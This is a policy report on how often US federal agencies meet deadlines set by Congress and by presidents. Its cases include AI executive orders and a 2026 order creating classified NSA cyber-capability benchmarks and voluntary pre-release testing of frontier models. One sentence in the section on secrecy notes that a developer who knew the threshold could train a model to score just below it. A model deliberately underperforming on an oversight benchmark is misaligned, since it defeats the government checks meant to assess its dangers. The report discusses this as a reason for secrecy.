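Congress passed the AI in Government Act in December 2020 as part of a large spending law, which President Trump signed on 27 December. The act gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, 270 days, until 23 September 2021, to send agencies a memorandum on their use of AI.

OMB published a draft in November 2023 and issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, according to Federal Budget IQ. In its response to public comments, OMB (2024) cited the Act's instruction as part of its legal authority for the memorandum. OMB missed the deadline by 917 days, about two and a half years.

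By then OMB had a second deadline for the same work. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave OMB 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. OMB issued the guidance on that day, which met the President's deadline but was two and a half years after the deadline Congress had set.

It is unclear why OMB took so long. The Act became law less than a month before a change of president, so a new administration had to carry it out. The job was probably feasible in 270 days, since OMB took under five months to turn a public draft into a final text, including considering 196 comments. But the draft came out within days of President Biden's order, so staff must have started on it earlier. AI had also become a much more prominent issue after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. OMB's legal duty had not changed since 2021, but by 2023 the President wanted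 the memorandum by a particular day.

The delay also held up later work. Agencies had to publish plans for complying with the memorandum within 180 days of its release, according to FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo*, which made the plans due in September 2024. If OMB had met the statutory deadline, they would have been due in March 2022. An agency that published its plan in September 2024 would count as punctual, even though the plan came two and a half years later than Congress intended.

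The Act remained in force after President Trump revoked the 2023 order. According to GAO, OMB then issued two new memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. OMB listed the Act among the laws behind its later requirements. OMB's AI guidance still draws complaints that it is slow. In July 2026 a GAO director, Marisol Cruz Cain, called OMB's privacy guidance "very lagging", according to MeriTalk, though she was not talking about a statutory deadline.

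### Why agencies are late

A rulemaking takes one to two years on average, and Congress often allows less. Atherley points out that such averages leave out the time spent drafting the proposal. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days from a rule's first notice in the Unified Agenda to final publication. On either measure, an agency given a year to write a rule from scratch would have to work faster than usual to meet the deadline. Some legislators and some of the regulators who missed their Dodd-Frank dates argued that the deadlines had been too short.

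The difficulty of tasks seems to matter more than their number. Agencies had about as many deadlines in 2000 as in 2011, but they met twice the share in 2000. Many of the 2011 rules were complex and came from two very large new laws. Significant rules also had longer average delays, which suggests that agencies miss deadlines by more when the work is difficult or contentious.

Staff and money probably explain part of NHTSA's record. When members of Congress asked GAO in 2020 to look into its delays, the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed head at any point in President Trump's term, according to Claims Journal (2020). NHTSA completed 37 final rules in the three years to December 2024, which it credits partly to extra money from the 2021 infrastructure law. Its funding has since fallen. *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog on Mandated Safety Rules* reports that the administration asked for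 a 6.8% cut for fiscal year 2026 and Congress provided $23 million less than the request.

In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Bertelli and Doherty (2019) studied every rule with a statutory deadline in the Unified Agenda between 1995 and 2012. They argue that agency managers decide when to act based on a rule's political feasibility and the agency's capacity to write it. If so, a deadline from Congress is only one factor in their decision, and they may let an unpopular rule miss its deadline even when they have the staff to finish it.

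Agencies also finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, according to *A Race for the Regs*, which uses data from 1997 to 2014. Atherley noticed that compliance was higher in the second terms of Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama than in their first. With only three presidents to compare, that could be a coincidence.

Review inside the executive branch takes time too. EPA acknowledged in the mid-1990s that it had missed more than 60% of the deadlines in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. According to GAO's *Clean Air Rulemaking*, EPA tried to speed up rulemaking in 1994 by sorting its rules into three categories and requiring less coordination between offices and less management review for the simpler ones. Officials expected this to save three months on each fast-track rule.

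Significant rules must also go through White House review, which an office within OMB conducts. Farber and O'Connell (2014) give the example of food-safety rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted before their statutory deadline but then had to send to the White House. In that situation, the agency misses the deadline even though its own staff finished in time. However, a 2012 study by McLaughlin and Ellig, cited in Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, found that White House reviews were shorter for rules that had a deadline.

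Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, analysed rulemaking by all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedural requirements systematically slowed agencies down. This makes it harder to attribute most missed deadlines to notice and comment, though the procedure can still make a very short deadline impossible to meet.

Meeting one deadline can also make it harder to meet another. An agency with a fixed staff can speed up one rule by taking people off another, and a court order can force it to do so. Porat describes legal scholar Eric Biber's argument that court deadlines make agencies spend money and time on work they had not budgeted for. Agencies take court deadlines more seriously. Atherley found that they met nearly 80% of just under 600 deadlines that came from litigation.

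One of these cases concerned hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that is dangerous to inhale. A union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for a stricter exposure limit in 1993, but little happened for almost a decade. After losing in court, the agency agreed in a 2002 settlement to propose a rule by October 2004 and finish it by February 2006, and it met both dates.

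Agencies may meet court deadlines more often than Congress's partly because of how the dates are chosen. The agency in the chromium case negotiated its own timetable, so it presumably agreed to dates it could meet. The mix of agencies may also matter, since more than 500 of the court deadlines applied to EPA and the Interior Department, which have the best records with statutory deadlines too. But when Atherley compared the two kinds of deadline within six bureaus, five of them met court deadlines considerably more often. The exception was the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which met only 46% of its court deadlines.

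### Whether deadlines still speed agencies up

An agency can miss a deadline and still finish earlier than it would have without one. Gersen and O'Connell found that a statutory deadline sped up rulemaking by about 100 days on average, although the effect was "relatively modest" for many agencies. With the average delay of 386 days, an agency with a rule due on 1 January 2027 would publish it in late January 2028. Without the deadline, it would take about 100 days longer and publish the rule around the start of May 2028. This illustration is rough because the two averages come from different comparisons.

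Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, reviewed the small literature on agency deadlines and concluded that deadlines generally make agencies decide faster. Besides Gersen and O'Connell, they cite a second broad study of federal rulemaking and a study of how quickly the FDA reviews new drugs.

It is unclear how much of the speed comes from the deadline itself, because Congress may set deadlines mostly for urgent rules that agencies would have hurried anyway. *A Race for the Regs* found that Congress is more likely to impose deadlines when one party controls the government, which is also when agencies work faster. It also found that deadlines were associated with a further gain in speed under those conditions, so party control doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Deadlines may also take staff time away from other rules, which these averages leave out.

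Agencies often publish a target date for finishing a rule. *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (Lavertu and Yackee, 2014) compared these targets with what happened to federal rules proposed over a ten-year period. If a proposed rule had a statutory deadline, the agency was more likely to set a target date and therefore more likely to finish the rule. But agencies tended to finish these rules later than they had forecast, so their targets were less accurate than those for other rules.

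Atherley interprets that result to mean that agencies with a statutory deadline set themselves overly optimistic targets. They have an obvious reason to do so, since publishing a realistic date would often mean admitting in advance that they would break the law. People who plan around an agency's forecast may therefore be worse informed when there is a deadline than when there isn't.

Carpenter and Grimmer use a mathematical model to explain why deadlines can make the timing of decisions less predictable. In the model, a regulator reviews a case, such as an application to sell a new drug, and learns more about the drug's benefits and dangers over time. At each moment the regulator can approve the drug or wait for more evidence. A deadline gives the regulator a bonus for deciding by a certain date.

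As the deadline approaches, the bonus for meeting it leads the regulator to approve some drugs it would otherwise have studied for longer. After the deadline, the regulator has no special reason to hurry with the remaining drugs. The average review gets shorter, but review times vary more under a wide range of plausible assumptions. The model is about drug approvals, so it applies only loosely to an agency that has to write a rule or a memorandum. Still, an official who has missed a deadline is in much the same position as the regulator after the deadline, unless someone sets a new date and cares whether the agency meets it.

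## How often agencies meet deadlines set by presidents

No count like Atherley's seems to exist for presidents' deadlines. Researchers have studied whether agencies carry out executive orders at all, and auditors have checked a few individual orders, mostly on AI and cybersecurity. Agencies eventually completed nearly all of the tasks that auditors examined from orders issued in 2021 and 2023, but outsiders could confirm the completion of only about a quarter of the tasks in two earlier AI orders. Most of the checks recorded whether an agency had finished a task but not when, so it is less clear how much of this work was on time.

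### Whether agencies carry out orders at all

In *Executive orders are not always effective* (2014), the political scientist Joshua Kennedy found that a given executive order had slightly less than a 2.5% chance of getting a response from an agency. He used data from 1989 to 2011 and counted a response only if the agency published a final rule that cited the order as part of its authority. The full study, *“Do This! Do That!” and Nothing Will Happen* (2015), traced orders across ten agencies.

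The figure is so low mainly because many orders don't call for a rule. Some only set up a temporary advisory committee, for example. The chance that an agency would respond with a rule rose to about 8.5% if the order named the agency, 35% if it asked for a formal rule, and just over 67% if it did both.

Kennedy's measure has no time limit, so a rule issued years late counts the same as one issued on time. It also leaves out memoranda, plans and reports, which are most of what AI orders ask for. OMB's March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI was on time, but it would count as no response.

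Agencies responded less often if their head was politically further from the president, although the agency's general political leaning made no difference. They also responded less often if more of their staff were political appointees. Kennedy suggests that such agencies may be less competently managed, but calls this speculation. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) later applied the same measure to 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Agencies were more likely to respond when the instruction was specific and when they had the capacity to comply. Agencies with more independence from the president were less responsive than others to orders that the White House had drafted without them.

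The White House often involves agencies in writing executive orders. For his book *By Executive Order* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige studied how orders were written, using a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 issued between 1937 and 2004, according to the regulation blog Notice & Comment. He also found more than 200 drafts in government archives that never became orders, according to Rosenblum's *Pluralizing the Executive*. Agencies outside the President's own office wrote 44% to 49% of orders almost entirely by themselves, according to a review from the Cato Institute.

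Rudalevige mainly studies how orders are written, so these figures don't directly measure whether agencies meet deadlines. But an agency that drafts its own order can choose tasks it has already started and dates it expects to meet. Adam White's *By Quasi-Legislative Order*, in Notice & Comment, describes most orders as agencies' priorities "spoken back to themselves with the president's signature". It also quotes Rudalevige as saying that "a lot of waiting lurks" behind orders that look like quick responses. A 60-day deadline starts at the signature, when an agency may already have been working on the task for months.

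### The 2019 and 2020 AI orders

President Trump signed two AI orders in his first term, one in February 2019 to promote American leadership in AI and one in December 2020 on the government's own use of the technology. Stanford University researchers checked whether agencies had implemented both orders and the AI in Government Act. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives their first results. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) gives a longer account.

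They divided the two orders and the Act into 45 requirements and, in October and November 2022, searched public sources for evidence on each one. They marked each requirement as implemented, not implemented or impossible to confirm. In ambiguous cases they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt. They left out one requirement because its deadline had not yet passed.

The white paper reported that less than 40% of the requirements could be verified as implemented, and the later paper put the share at 27%. The later paper's text gives this as 11 of 45, but its percentages fit 12 implemented, 26 unconfirmed and 7 not implemented. They also imply that agencies had verifiably implemented 9 of the 23 requirements in the 2019 order, 2 of the 16 in the 2020 order and 1 of the 6 in the Act. (The table with these percentages appears to have the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" the wrong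 way round.)

Many of these requirements had no date. Lawrence and colleagues report that agencies did better on tasks that had a deadline and a specific product. But they counted late tasks as implemented, and at least three of the nine from the 2019 order were late. OMB's memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI came out in November 2020, about 16 months after its deadline. A report on cloud computing for AI research was also about 16 months late, and a request for public comments on access to federal data was two months late.

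The OMB memorandum set a deadline of May 2021 for agencies to publish their plans for regulating AI. By November 2022, only 5 of the 41 agencies the researchers examined (12%) had published plans. The Department of Energy's plan had the word "None" in every section.

The 12% figure may understate compliance, because nobody outside the government knew which agencies had to write a plan. The order covered agencies with regulatory powers and certain kinds of AI work, and a White House committee was to decide which ones qualified. The researchers asked for the list and didn't get it, so they made their own. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the White House science office had not told agencies which of them were covered. GAO recommended that the office tell them, and the office disagreed.

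Agencies also had to publish a list of their uses of AI by March 2022. Of the 220 agencies that this requirement might have covered, 168 had not published one, though some of them may not have used AI. Of the 49 agencies that an earlier government study had found using AI, 23 had not published a list.

After the white paper came out in December 2022, at least eight agencies published a list or an explanation, including the Treasury and the Departments of Education and Transportation. Lawrence and colleagues attribute most of the poor record to a lack of staff, expertise and leadership, and to vague instructions. But the quick response to their paper suggests that some agencies had treated the list as a low priority. The timing of the 2020 order probably contributed too, since President Trump signed it after losing the election and left the work to his successor.

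By the end of 2023, compliance had improved but was still incomplete. GAO found that 10 of 23 large civilian agencies had met all of the AI requirements that applied to them individually, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. In February 2024, more than three years after the 2020 order, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published an inventory the order had called for. GAO also counted one of OMB's overdue tasks, a public roadmap for its AI guidance, as complete because President Biden's 2023 order listed OMB's tasks and deadlines.

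### The 2023 AI order

President Biden's order was much more detailed. Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements in it. Many had deadlines, which ranged from 30 to 540 days.

On 28 January 2024, 90 days after the signing, 21 of the requirements were due. The White House published a list of completed actions that covered all 21. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) looked for evidence beyond that list. By 8 February, HAI could verify that 11 of the 21 were fully implemented and 8 were in progress, but it found no conclusive evidence for the other two. HAI called this a 90% success rate, which includes the tasks in progress. The rate for fully implemented requirements alone is 52%.

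The White House may still have been right about all 21. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, didn't publish details of agencies' assessments of how AI could endanger critical infrastructure, and those details might have helped an attacker. The Commerce Department didn't disclose what AI companies had told it about their most powerful models. HAI accepted that some of this secrecy was justified. It also marked a task as "in progress" if the order required continuing work, even when the agency had taken the initial step.

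Other gaps are harder to justify. According to the White House, the Transportation Department had set up a working group on AI and asked several committees for advice. HAI found no details of the group or the requests beyond the White House list, although neither seems sensitive.

GAO could examine agencies' internal documents and interview their officials, which gave it better access than the Stanford researchers had. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered 13 of the order's requirements and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them by June 2024. This is good evidence that the agencies did the work, but it doesn't show that they met the deadlines.

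Eleven of the 13 tasks had due dates. Some agencies were clearly on time. For example, a White House task force on hiring AI specialists first met in November 2023, a month before its deadline. But the General Services Administration, which manages government buildings and purchasing, didn't issue its framework for approving new cloud technologies until 27 June 2024, though the framework was due in January. Agencies therefore completed at most 10 of the 11 dated tasks on time. FedScoop nevertheless reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 "by the March 2024 deadline".

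GAO's choice of tasks also made a high score more likely. It selected only requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected how the whole government manages AI or hires AI staff, and had clear deliverables. Two of the 13 required officials only to "consider" something. None was about testing frontier models. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to write guidelines for developing and testing such models safely, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). That deadline was 26 July 2024, nearly four months after GAO's cut-off.

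Agencies also did better on follow-up work. OMB's March 2024 memorandum gave them until September to publish either a plan for complying with it or a statement that they didn't use the kinds of AI it covered. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 86% had done so by 20 October 2024, compared with 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order. The 86% covers only large agencies, whereas the 12% includes several small ones, so part of the improvement may reflect which agencies were counted.

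### The 2021 cybersecurity order

President Biden's May 2021 cybersecurity order is a useful comparison because GAO audited it after all its deadlines had passed. Every dated task was due by May 2022. The order followed the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers got into federal systems through a compromised software update.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) found that agencies had completed 49 of 55 requirements by March 2024. Five were partly complete and one didn't apply, so agencies had completed 91% of the 54 that applied. But the audit came 22 months after the last deadline, and the total doesn't show how many of the 49 were completed on time.

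GAO drew the 55 requirements from a list of 115 provisions. It left out those that didn't involve leading or overseeing the whole government, and combined some that depended on each other. Most of the 55 required three central agencies to do tasks such as writing guidance, recommending contract terms and collecting reports.

Changes to agencies' own computer systems were harder. The order told agencies to adopt multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, by November 2021. At a hearing about a year after the order, members of Congress complained that only 13 agencies out of dozens had fully done so, according to PubKGroup's *CISO and CISA Report to Congress on Cyber EO Progress*. GAO's audit marked the two related tasks as fully implemented, but those tasks were for the government's cybersecurity agency to receive progress reports on this work and explanations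 from agencies that couldn't finish it.

GAO was also fairly generous about what it accepted as complete. The order created a Cyber Safety Review Board and required it to review the SolarWinds breach first. The board's first review instead covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. GAO still counted the requirement as fully met because the government had reviewed SolarWinds separately and the board's report included information from that review.

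In another completed task, the cybersecurity agency recommended contract terms that would make government suppliers report cyber incidents, but officials didn't propose a rule based on those recommendations until October 2023.

### Orders from 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second-term orders contain many deadlines, but there is much less evidence on whether agencies met them. The largest set of deadlines comes from the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 order that directed the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for AI-assisted science. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces the text.

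Another order, signed the following month, targeted state AI laws. An account in the National Law Review, apparently written before the signing, describes a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. On 29 September 2026, the President signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress.

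In the table, "unconfirmed" does not mean late. The June 2026 order on frontier models is not included.

| Order | Task | Due | Delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy, 23 January 2025 | Revise two OMB memoranda on AI | 24 March 2025 | Yes, but date unconfirmed | Federal Register; GAO |
| AI policy, 23 January 2025 | Submit an AI Action Plan to the President | 22 July 2025 | Yes, by 24 November 2025, but exact date unconfirmed | Federal Register; Ballotpedia |
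| Biological research, May 2025 | Revise rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 90 days after the order | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |
| Genesis Mission, 24 November 2025 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges | 23 January 2026 | Unconfirmed | Ballotpedia |
| Genesis Mission | Identify available computing resources | 22 February 2026 | Unconfirmed | Ballotpedia |
| Genesis Mission | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data | 24 March 2026 | Unconfirmed | Ballotpedia |
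| Genesis Mission | Review laboratories that could run AI-directed experiments | 22 July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Ballotpedia |
| Genesis Mission | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform | 21 August 2026 | Unconfirmed | Ballotpedia |
| Genesis Mission | Send the President a first annual report | 24 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Ballotpedia |
| State AI laws, 11 December 2025 | Set up a task force to challenge state laws | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | National Law Review |
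| "Super intelligence", 29 September 2026 | Draft a legal definition for Congress | 28 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Stanciuc |

Two of these tasks are known to be complete. The Genesis Mission order describes the administration as already implementing the AI Action Plan, and GAO reports that OMB issued two new memoranda. Without delivery dates, neither task can count towards an on-time rate.

Some of the tasks would be hard for outsiders to check because the Genesis Mission order doesn't require the Department of Energy to publish any of the work in the table. The list of challenges goes to the science adviser, and the annual report goes to the President. Other tasks only require the department to "identify" or "review" something. For the August 2026 task, the department only had to "seek to demonstrate" a working platform, so it could arguably comply by trying and failing.

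### Whether agencies keep presidents' deadlines better than Congress's

The 91% for the cybersecurity order can't be compared with Atherley's 47.4% for Congress's deadlines, which is an on-time rate. The two kinds of rate can differ widely for the same work:

| Tasks | Finished when checked | On time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 | 404 of 452 (89%), April 2005 | 82 of 338 deadlines (24%) |
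| Reports by the vehicle safety agency to Congress | 19 of 19 (100%), 2022 | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| 2019 AI order | 9 of 23 (39%) verified, November 2022 | Unknown, but at least three late |
| 2021 cybersecurity order | 49 of 54 that applied (91%), March 2024 | Unknown |
| 2023 AI order, GAO's selection | 13 of 13 (100%), June 2024 | At most 10 of 11 with a date (91%) |

Agencies completed almost the same share of requirements under the cybersecurity order as under the Clean Air Act. They took less than three years for the order and more than 14 for the Act, but many of the Act's requirements were to issue binding rules.

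Comparing how the same office handled similar work for the President and for Congress is more informative. OMB's AI memorandum, for example, met President Biden's deadline but missed Congress's by two and a half years.

The AI in Government Act required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to send Congress a plan for a new job category for AI specialists by May 2021, and to create the category and estimate how many such staff agencies needed by July 2022. By May 2024, OPM had produced the estimate but had not created the category, according to GAO. The 2023 order gave OPM four tasks on hiring and pay, due between December 2023 and February 2024, and OPM had completed all four by June 2024. In comments published by Stanford Law School, Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, praised OPM's work on the order but called its delays under the Act "puzzling".

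Lawrence and colleagues found the same pattern for the older orders. By late 2022, agencies had met none of the Act's four dated requirements but had completed at least some of the dated tasks in the orders. But four requirements are very few, and all of them either were assigned to OMB and OPM or depended on OMB's late memorandum.

These cases suggest that agencies act faster for the President, but other things differed as well. OPM's tasks under the order were mostly easier than creating a job category for the whole government. It had to review its hiring rules, consider an exemption, coordinate a recruitment drive and issue guidance on pay. OMB's work was much the same, but AI had become a more urgent topic in the meantime.

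Easier tasks can't explain everything, because agencies also miss deadlines for work that needs no binding rule, such as the vehicle safety agency's reports to Congress and OMB's 2020 memorandum on regulating AI. The White House also followed up more closely on the 2023 order than on the earlier ones. According to GAO, the task force on hiring met weekly at first, and a new White House council on AI met every four to six weeks. Under the 2019 order, the White House science office would not say which agencies had to write a plan. If this kind of pressure is what makes agencies punctual, presidential deadlines are reliable only while the President remains interested in them.

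Congress also put pressure on agencies. Stanford HAI reports that after its 2022 study, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates on their AI work. *Participatory unilateralism* (Benn, 2025) argues more generally that congressional committees can use oversight to influence how agencies carry out executive orders. Congress, as well as the White House, may therefore have contributed to the better record under the 2023 order.

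The way people collect the evidence probably also makes compliance with presidents' deadlines look better than it is. An administration wants to announce that it met its own dates, and outsiders have less reason to document a missed presidential deadline than a statutory one because they can't sue over it. Self-reporting also affects studies of Congress's deadlines, since agencies supply many of the dates, but those studies rely less on the White House's own announcements.

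The selection of tasks also affects how often agencies appear to meet deadlines. Agencies help write many executive orders and can steer the President away from dates they can't meet. Congress has less reason to accept an agency's timetable. Auditors also tend to pick tasks with clear products, which are the easiest to finish and to check.

It is plausible that agencies meet presidents' deadlines more often than Congress's when the White House actively follows up, at least for guidance, plans and committees. But the direct evidence comes mainly from OMB, which is part of the President's own staff, and OPM. Agencies' response to the 2019 and 2020 orders shows that they can neglect a president's instructions about as badly as they neglect Congress's.

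## Whether meeting the date produces oversight

Officials may learn nothing new about frontier models even when agencies meet an executive order's deadlines. All the deadlines in Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models and cyber defence, have passed. A White House official maintains that agencies finished the order's central product, a framework for early access to powerful models, on time. But the White House has kept the framework secret, so outsiders can't judge what the deadline achieved.

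### The tasks and their wording

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Five of its provisions were due within 30 days, by 2 July, and two within 60 days, by 1 August. Section 3, one of the 60-day provisions, contains two tasks, so there are eight tasks in total. Quotations are from the White House text.

| Provision | Who had to act | Task | Due | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
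| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for classified and military systems | "Prioritize" the defence of those systems | 2 July | No, because the order names no product |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | "Prioritize" the defence of the department's systems | 2 July | No, for the same reason |
| 2(c) | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | "Release" binding directives and other guidance | 2 July | Yes, for the most part |
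| 2(d) | Treasury | "Form" a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | 2 July | Its existence, but not whether it works |
| 2(e) | OMB | "Determine" whether grant money is available for AI tools that find vulnerabilities | 2 July | Only if OMB announces its answer |
| 2(f) | OPM | "Expand" hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | 1 August | Only with figures from before the order |
| 3(a) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | "Develop" classified tests and set a threshold | 1 August | No |
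| 3(b) | Treasury, NSA and CISA | "Design" a voluntary framework with developers | 1 August | Only if officials publish it |

It is almost impossible to show that an agency failed to "prioritize" something. For the committee, the nearest thing to public evidence is a presidential memorandum from the same month, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (White House, 2026), which sets out how the committee and the NSA govern the security of these systems. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum directed the re-establishment of the committee. That was the President's act, so it doesn't show what the committee did by 2 July. The Secretary of War could have met the other deadline with an internal memo that nobody outside the department ever saw.

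CISA's task is the easiest to check. On 10 June, eight days after the signing, CISA (2026) announced a binding directive requiring civilian agencies to patch their most dangerous software flaws first, judged by factors such as whether attackers already exploit a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The announcement does not mention the order, but Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director had promised a directive implementing it on 4 June. CISA had probably started work before the President signed. He had postponed signing an earlier version two weeks before, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), so agencies had some warning.

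The directive covers only part of what the order required. CISA also had to expand services that use AI for defence, and to help local governments, hospitals and banks get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA was supposed to provide that help by 2 July, but officials had until 1 August to decide which models were covered.

The Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, appears to have been late. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) dates the launch to 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The announcement described the clearinghouse as already receiving and ranking reports of vulnerabilities (White House, 2026), so the Treasury may have formed it somewhat earlier. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, officials worked with Carnegie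 Mellon University on a platform for receiving the reports and planned to use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the announcement did not name the participating companies or explain how officials would choose which software to test, how long findings would stay confidential, or whether software makers had to commit to fixing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027. Gold Eagle will improve security only if companies write and install patches, and the launch date does not show whether they will.

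OMB could have met its deadline by deciding that no grant money was available. It does not appear to have announced a decision. OPM had to "expand" a hiring route it had already opened, so to check compliance, an outsider would need to know how many people OPM had placed through that route before and after the order. *OPM Directs Agencies to Prioritize AI and Tech Hiring* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that in August OPM told agencies to include hiring for AI and cybersecurity in their staffing plans. That instruction is broader and doesn't show that OPM had expanded this route by 1 August.

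If the CISA directive counts as on time and Gold Eagle as late, the order's on-time rate could be anywhere from one in eight to seven in eight, because the only evidence on the other six tasks is officials' word or documents that the public can't see.

### How section 3 is supposed to work

Section 3 is the part of the order about overseeing frontier models. The process begins with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. Other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, do not count towards the result.

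The director of the NSA then sets a threshold on the benchmark, above which a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model, because it only has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether theirs qualifies. Liu, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, interprets the order as giving both decisions to the NSA.

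If a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The framework is supposed to contain rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property for this period. The order doesn't set a minimum length of access or specify what officials should test, or what should happen if they find something dangerous.

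The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early, mainly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems before more people can use it. The order has no criteria for choosing partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

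The last clause of section 3 rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway, because that would have required a statute. Under section 3, officials may examine a model if its developer agrees, but they can't stop its release. The Commerce Department had to use export controls to act against Fable 5.

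### What happened after the deadline

The 60-day deadline fell on a Saturday. On Monday 3 August, an unnamed White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft beforehand. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also cites a White House official, possibly the same person, who gave no details about the framework's contents. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) repeats that the framework met its deadline but relies on Axios. The public evidence that officials were on time therefore consists of one or two anonymous statements.

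The next day, officials met company representatives to review the "current draft", and it was unclear whether this was final, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). People at the meeting suggested a further event, perhaps to continue the discussion. Both accounts could be accurate if officials had finished a version by Saturday but still expected to change it. The order required them only to "design" a framework, so it is hard to say what would count as unfinished.

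The official's statement was also about the framework, and did not mention the benchmark or the threshold, which the framework needs to operate. Officials may well have finished those too, but until the NSA sets a threshold, a developer can't find out whether its model is covered.

The press has reported some of the framework's contents. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models, which only the developer controls, under agreed security terms. The framework reportedly also states that it doesn't restrict released open models, which anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) also describes an exemption for open models. The order itself didn't distinguish between open and closed models, so officials appear to have narrowed the scheme while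 writing the framework. This gap is significant because a developer can't recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by late August the NSA had a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. That suggests at least some had joined, but it does not show whether officials had tested a model under the new terms.

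CBS News reported in September that the White House had still not released the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner reported the same in mid-October, and the open questions Conner listed included who had access to the text and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework does not appear to have been published since.

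### Whether the secrecy is justified

There are good reasons to keep the NSA's benchmark and threshold secret. Hackers could use a published threshold to work out which models are worth stealing, and published test questions to learn which skills the government considers most dangerous. A developer who knew the threshold could also train a model to score just below it.

The companies taking part may also know all they need to, because the three leading developers saw a draft and a larger group attended the August meeting. A scheme in which the NSA tests models from a few large developers could work without the public reading the terms.

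These arguments are weaker for the framework itself. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, although it doesn't require the framework to be published either. Instructions for submitting a model, rules for protecting it and criteria for choosing partners would do little to help an attacker. The official who spoke to Axios didn't claim otherwise, and said only that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. Forlini notes that the White House might have been protecting national security, or might not have wanted comments from outside experts.

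Officials could also rely less on the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that the trigger for a review, whether public or classified, should work as a screen alongside other checks, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports and a look at how the developer releases the model. These checks would reduce the damage from a badly chosen threshold, even a secret one.

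Companies outside the process are at a disadvantage. Axios reported that firms the White House did not invite in August remained "in the dark" about the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right groups wanted the text published. Even inside the large companies, few people may know how the classified parts work. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* objects that most staff at AI labs have no security clearance.

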